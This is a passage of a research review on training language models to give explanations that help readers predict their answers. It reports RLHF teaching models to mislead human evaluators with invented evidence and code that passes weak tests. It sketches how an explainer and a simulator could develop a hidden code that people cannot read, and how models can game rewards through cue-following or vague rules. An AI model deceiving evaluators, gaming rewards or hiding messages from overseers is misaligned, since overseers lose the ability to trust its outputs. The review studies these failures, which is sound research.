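In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, without any reward designed to encourage deception. Llama 2 7B read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked.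 The researchers imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
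| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points higher |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance, even though the raters whose judgments shaped that reward had no time limit. After RLHF, Llama defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some contained errors but passed every test the students wrote.

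These people judged whether an output was correct and did not predict the model's next answer. The effect of RLHF on prediction could depend on the question. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer makes that answer very easy to guess, so RLHF might improve forward simulation. But an invented quotation doesn't help people predict how Llama will answer a question about another passage. RLHF doesn't reward explanations for helping with such predictions, and Chen and colleagues found that plausibility was almost unrelated to simulation precision.

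### A game between explainer and simulator

Researchers can also reward an explanation directly when it leads a simulator to the right prediction. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training two T5 models together. One answered questions and explained its answers, and the other predicted those answers. The explainer kept its usual training on correct answers and human explanations, with a third loss added:

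L_exp = −(1/N) · Σ [ α · log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ, êᵢ) − (1 − α) · log p(ŷᵢ | êᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the question, ŷᵢ is the explainer's answer, êᵢ is its explanation, and p is the probability that the simulator gives to that answer. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator predict the answer when it also sees the question. The second term penalizes leakage by growing when the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The weight α sets the balance between them.

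One version of the game used the probabilities as the reward instead of their logarithms. The table applies that version to the question of where John found his old water hose, using α = 0.5 and made-up probabilities. The explainer's answer is "garage".

| Explanation | Probability of "garage" with the question | From the explanation alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He found it in the garage." | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
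| "It was close to where he parks." | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "People keep hoses in a shed." | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The penalty works as intended on the first explanation, which only restates the answer. But the third gets the highest reward even though it points to the wrong place, because the question's mention of a car is enough to keep the simulator's prediction correct. The objective also has no term for what the simulator would predict from the question alone, so an explanation can get a reward without helping the simulator.

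The results were modest. The table gives LAS in percentage points for two ways of training the explainer. The first approximates the gradient of the loss, which cannot be computed exactly because the explainer chooses discrete words. The second uses reinforcement learning.

| Design and dataset | Without the game | With approximate gradients | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
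| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

With approximate gradients, only one of the four changes was significant, the one for MT-RE on SNLI, and it may be due to chance. When Hase and colleagues retrained MT-RE without the game from other random starting values, it scored −5.55 and −4.66, both better than −10.08. The significance test accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about those results. With approximate gradients, the leakage penalty reduced the share of MT-RA's explanations that leaked on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21%.

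Training the two models together could also lead them to develop a code that people can't read. Suppose the explainer starts its text with "people" when it chooses the first option and with "someone" when it chooses the second. The simulator could learn this and predict every answer, while a human reader would see an ordinary sentence and learn nothing from it. The leakage penalty wouldn't detect this code, because the order of the options appears only in the question.

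Hase and colleagues warn that the game may widen the difference between what a text conveys to models and what it conveys to people, which they call pragmatic drift. Training on human explanations should limit this, but the model's explanations still became less like human ones. MT-RA's BLEU score on SNLI fell from 19.41 to 16.61 with approximate gradients and to 9.83 with reinforcement learning. Less human-like explanations may still convey the same thing to people and models. Testing this would require having people predict the T5's answers from these explanations, which the study did not do.

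### Counterfactual simulation training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) returned to the idea with much larger models. The simulator is a prompted language model that stays fixed during training, so it and the explainer can't develop a code together. The explainer could still adapt to how that particular simulator responds.

The explained models were mainly gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. In one experiment, Hase and Potts added a cue to a two-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The counterfactual question was the same question without the cue. The simulator read the question with the cue, the model's chain of thought and its answer, and then predicted what the model would answer without the cue. To allow a correct prediction, the chain of thought has to attribute the answer to the cue when the cue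 changed it, and not otherwise.

If the simulator predicted wrongly, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrote the chain of thought, with up to ten attempts, until the prediction came out right. Training then made the good text more likely and the bad text less likely:

L = −R · log p(good text and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(bad text and answer))

The weight R was five times larger for text that made the simulator right where one that saw only the model's answer was wrong, or wrong where that one was right.

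One question was about a man who set fire to waste paper in a restaurant's toilet so that he could leave without paying. It came with a cue that a Stanford professor favoured answer B. Before training, Qwen3-235B gave a long legal argument for B. After training, it argued for A and wrote that it would answer A, but then wrote that it would defer to the professor and answer B. From the explanation after training, a reader can easily predict that the model would choose A without the cue.

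Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score for such predictions by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. Telling Qwen3-235B how the test worked raised the score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training.

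In the other experiment, a language model wrote more varied counterfactual questions, for example by asking about different entities or replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts tried to keep only questions that the simulator and the explained model would answer differently, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the simulator's accuracy on these questions by only about two points.

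Only part of that small gain came from better explanations. The advantage of reading the chain of thought over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On questions about everyday morality and law, the model's answers became easier to predict with or without the chain of thought. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

### Why 35 points in one test and two in the other

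Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The two-point gain is in ordinary accuracy, while the 35-point gain is in a measure called G-mean:

G-mean = √( share of changed answers caught × (1 − false-alarm rate) )

Suppose a cue changes 35% of a model's answers, about the average for gpt-oss-120b with the training cues on MMLU. If the simulator goes from catching 20% of those changes to 60%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 3%, G-mean rises by 32 points but accuracy by only 14. G-mean is a fair measure of how well a monitor detects cues, but a gain in G-mean can't be compared directly with a gain in accuracy.

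The tasks also differ a great deal. In the cue task, the prompt contains the one thing that will change, and the follow-up is always the question the model has just worked through. The model can therefore include the answer to the follow-up in its explanation, as Qwen3-235B did when it wrote that it would have chosen A. This resembles label leakage, except that the explanation gives away the next answer instead of the current one. This helps someone who wants to know whether a cue mattered, but the model can do it without describing how it reaches answers in general.

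When questions vary, the model has to explain its reasoning without being told which part the next question will test. Hase and Potts showed how much this matters by moving the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one. The model then had to describe how a cue would affect it before being shown the cue. Its explanation was no help if it discussed a comment marking the correct answer and the next question instead cited a professor. Hase and Potts suggest this may be why the gains on varied questions were so small.

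Good training examples were also harder to make for the varied questions. Rewriting produced a chain of thought that led to the right prediction nearly every time with cues, but only 70% to 80% of the time with varied questions.

When training does work on a varied question, the change in the explanation can be subtle. One SNLI caption describes a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground, and gpt-oss-120b must say whether he is hiking. Before training, it answered that the caption doesn't imply this, because he might be on a street. The counterfactual caption puts him on a mountain trail, so the simulator predicted that gpt-oss-120b would change its answer, but the answer stayed the same. After training, gpt-oss-120b's explanation was that he could just be standing. That reason still applies on a mountain trail, and the simulator predicted the answer correctly.

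*Would this change your answer?* cites the difference between 35 and two points as evidence that results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general. Other results from Hase and Potts also suggest this. Training with cues did not carry over to varied questions, nor did training on varied questions carry over to cues. Training with cues did carry over to new datasets and to new cues that favoured an answer, but much less well to cues that argued against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though it had trained on those cues.

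The reward can also encourage a model to follow cues, which is the behaviour it is meant to expose. An explanation earns the extra weight mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer, so a model can increase its reward by following cues more often and reporting that it did. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it kept the rate at which cues changed answers roughly constant in large models, while higher weights could raise that rate.

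### Rewarding consistency

A model may explain its answer about sparrows by stating that all birds can fly, and then answer that penguins can't. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained models on synthetic examples in which explanations agree across related questions. This improved consistency by 10.0% on the four datasets used for training and by 4.5% on seven others. These are relative gains, so 10.0% would raise a score of 60% to 66%, and 4.5% would raise it to about 63%. More consistent explanations don't necessarily help readers predict the model's answers better than they could without an explanation.

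*Self-CTRL* instead rewards agreement between a model's stated rules and its behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B described how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responded to such requests without seeing its description. A jury of language models, each following a different ethical theory, scored whether the response complied with the stated rule. The researchers could then train the model to change its stated rules, its behaviour, or both, so that they matched.

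Gemini 2.5 Flash was the simulator. In one test, it predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without Llama's rules. In another, it read a rule and wrote a request that Llama should refuse.

| What training changed | NSG for predicting refusals | Share of requests refused as the rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| The rules | 0.81 | 92% |
| The behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |
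| Both | 0.66 | 91% |

An NSG of 0.81 is far above the 0.11 to 0.37 that Mayne and colleagues found for ordinary self-explanations, but the task is much narrower because Llama only had to describe when it refuses. At first, Llama complied with many requests that it would have refused according to its rules. Changing the rules to reflect this would have been enough to correct many of Gemini's predictions.

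Training Llama's behaviour to fit the rules is close to what Cushman describes in people, who may make up a reason and then adopt it. The training made Llama safer, cutting the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but it did not make the rules useful to Gemini. The rules were still vague, so Gemini could interpret them differently from the Llama judges that had enforced them.

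The main danger of this signal is that it can reward vague rules. In early attempts, models often ended up giving "be safe" as their principle in every situation. Such a rule scores well for consistency because it is hard to contradict, but it barely helps a reader predict the next response. The researchers countered this by asking for specific conditions and by choosing judges who would disagree about a vague rule. The method also needs requests that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that there was little behaviour for testing its rules about when to refuse.

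It is harder to be vague with numbers. In a separate experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, but for half of them it saw only sequences of flips and never the probability of heads. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between its stated and actual biases rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

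### Training on facts about the model

Researchers can also run experiments on a model and train it to report the results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the original's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

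The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen. The untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers changed. When Li and colleagues changed Qwen's internal activations instead of its input, the trained Qwen again predicted the effects better than the trained Llama (64.0% against 54.1%).

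These results suggest privileged self-knowledge, but *Would this change your answer?* found no sign of it when testing more varied changes to prompts. After the same training, a Llama model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen matched Llama at predicting Llama's. Perhaps a model can detect the influence of a standard hint in its own activations more easily than the influence of an arbitrary detail.

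In both studies, the trained model answers a question about a specific change and doesn't have to write an explanation for somebody else. *Would this change your answer?* shows that writing such explanations is harder to teach. After training on yes/no questions about changes to prompts, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from the same transcripts. The researchers also trained both models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.

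The difference probably comes from the training material. The yes/no answers were based on measured outcomes, while the explanations were written by an AI investigator that had run experiments, and the researchers expected many of them to be partly wrong. Training on these explanations is therefore another form of imitation, since a model can learn the investigator's confident, detailed style without having run any experiments on the new case. A strong simulator already predicts well from the transcript, so a wrong detail can make its predictions worse by a larger margin.

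Another way to supply training targets is to build explanations from measurements. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a word that influenced a classification by a Llama 2-based model, inserts it into a template and trains the model on the result. The study calls these explanations pseudo-faithful because they are only meant to be more faithful than the model's original ones. Naming one influential word explains little of a decision, and it may not help a reader predict what happens when other words change.

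Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making complex decisions. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Further training improved the reports, including for decisions the models had not been specially trained to make. Accurate weights could be very useful to a reader, as they were to GPT-4 when Mills and colleagues had it predict a simple formula. But reported weights are useful only to the extent that the model's decisions follow a weighted sum.

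### The signals compared

| Training signal | What it rewards | Likely failure | Measured effect on prediction | Were people the readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Text like a person's | Supports the right answer when the model gives another | LAS from −15.83 to 10.32, depending on the design | Three researchers, on a small sample |
| Approval | Output that raters accept | Persuasive errors | Not measured | Yes, but they judged correctness |
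| Simulator's success, 2020 game | Correct predictions without leakage | A code that people can't read | One of four LAS changes significant | No |
| Simulator's success, 2026 | Correct predictions on counterfactual questions | Works mainly for familiar kinds of cue | About 35 points of G-mean with cues, 2 points of accuracy without | No |
| Consistency | Agreement between explanation and behaviour | Rules too vague to be wrong | NSG from −0.09 to 0.81 for refusals | No |
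| Facts about the model | Correct reports of experiments | Confident but wrong details in free text | Self-prediction up from 8.9% to 83.4% with hints; free text misled strong simulators | No |

The effects in the table were measured in different ways, so their sizes can't be ranked. The last column shows a larger gap in the evidence, because the training signals designed most directly to improve prediction have been tested only on language models, not people. Hong and Roth found that language models and people often make different predictions from the same explanation.

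### What ordinary post-training does

Commercial models go through several training stages, most of which aren't designed to improve explanations. Mayne and colleagues examined the combined effect of such stages in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released copies from each stage. After pretraining on large amounts of text, Olmo learns from example responses, then from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally from rewards for verifiably correct answers in areas such as maths and coding. They measured how much Olmo's self-explanations at each stage helped language models predict its answers to new questions.

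NSG stayed flat or fell during pretraining, then rose overall during post-training. This pattern held for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both with and without extended reasoning. NSG reached 34.3% in the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the version without extended reasoning, it dropped after an extra round of training on example responses, then recovered.

So preference training doesn't always make explanations less predictive. The persuasion that Wen and colleagues found may harm prediction less than it harms judgements of correctness, or other parts of Olmo's training may outweigh it. Olmo's NSG could also have risen partly because post-training made its answers more stable, which can raise NSG without better explanations. A model that answers the same question differently each time can't be fully predicted from any explanation, and Mayne and colleagues estimate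 that this alone limits Qwen3-32B to an NSG of 77.8%. Olmo is only one model family, and because its developers didn't vary the training stages separately, the analysis can't show which kind of training helped.
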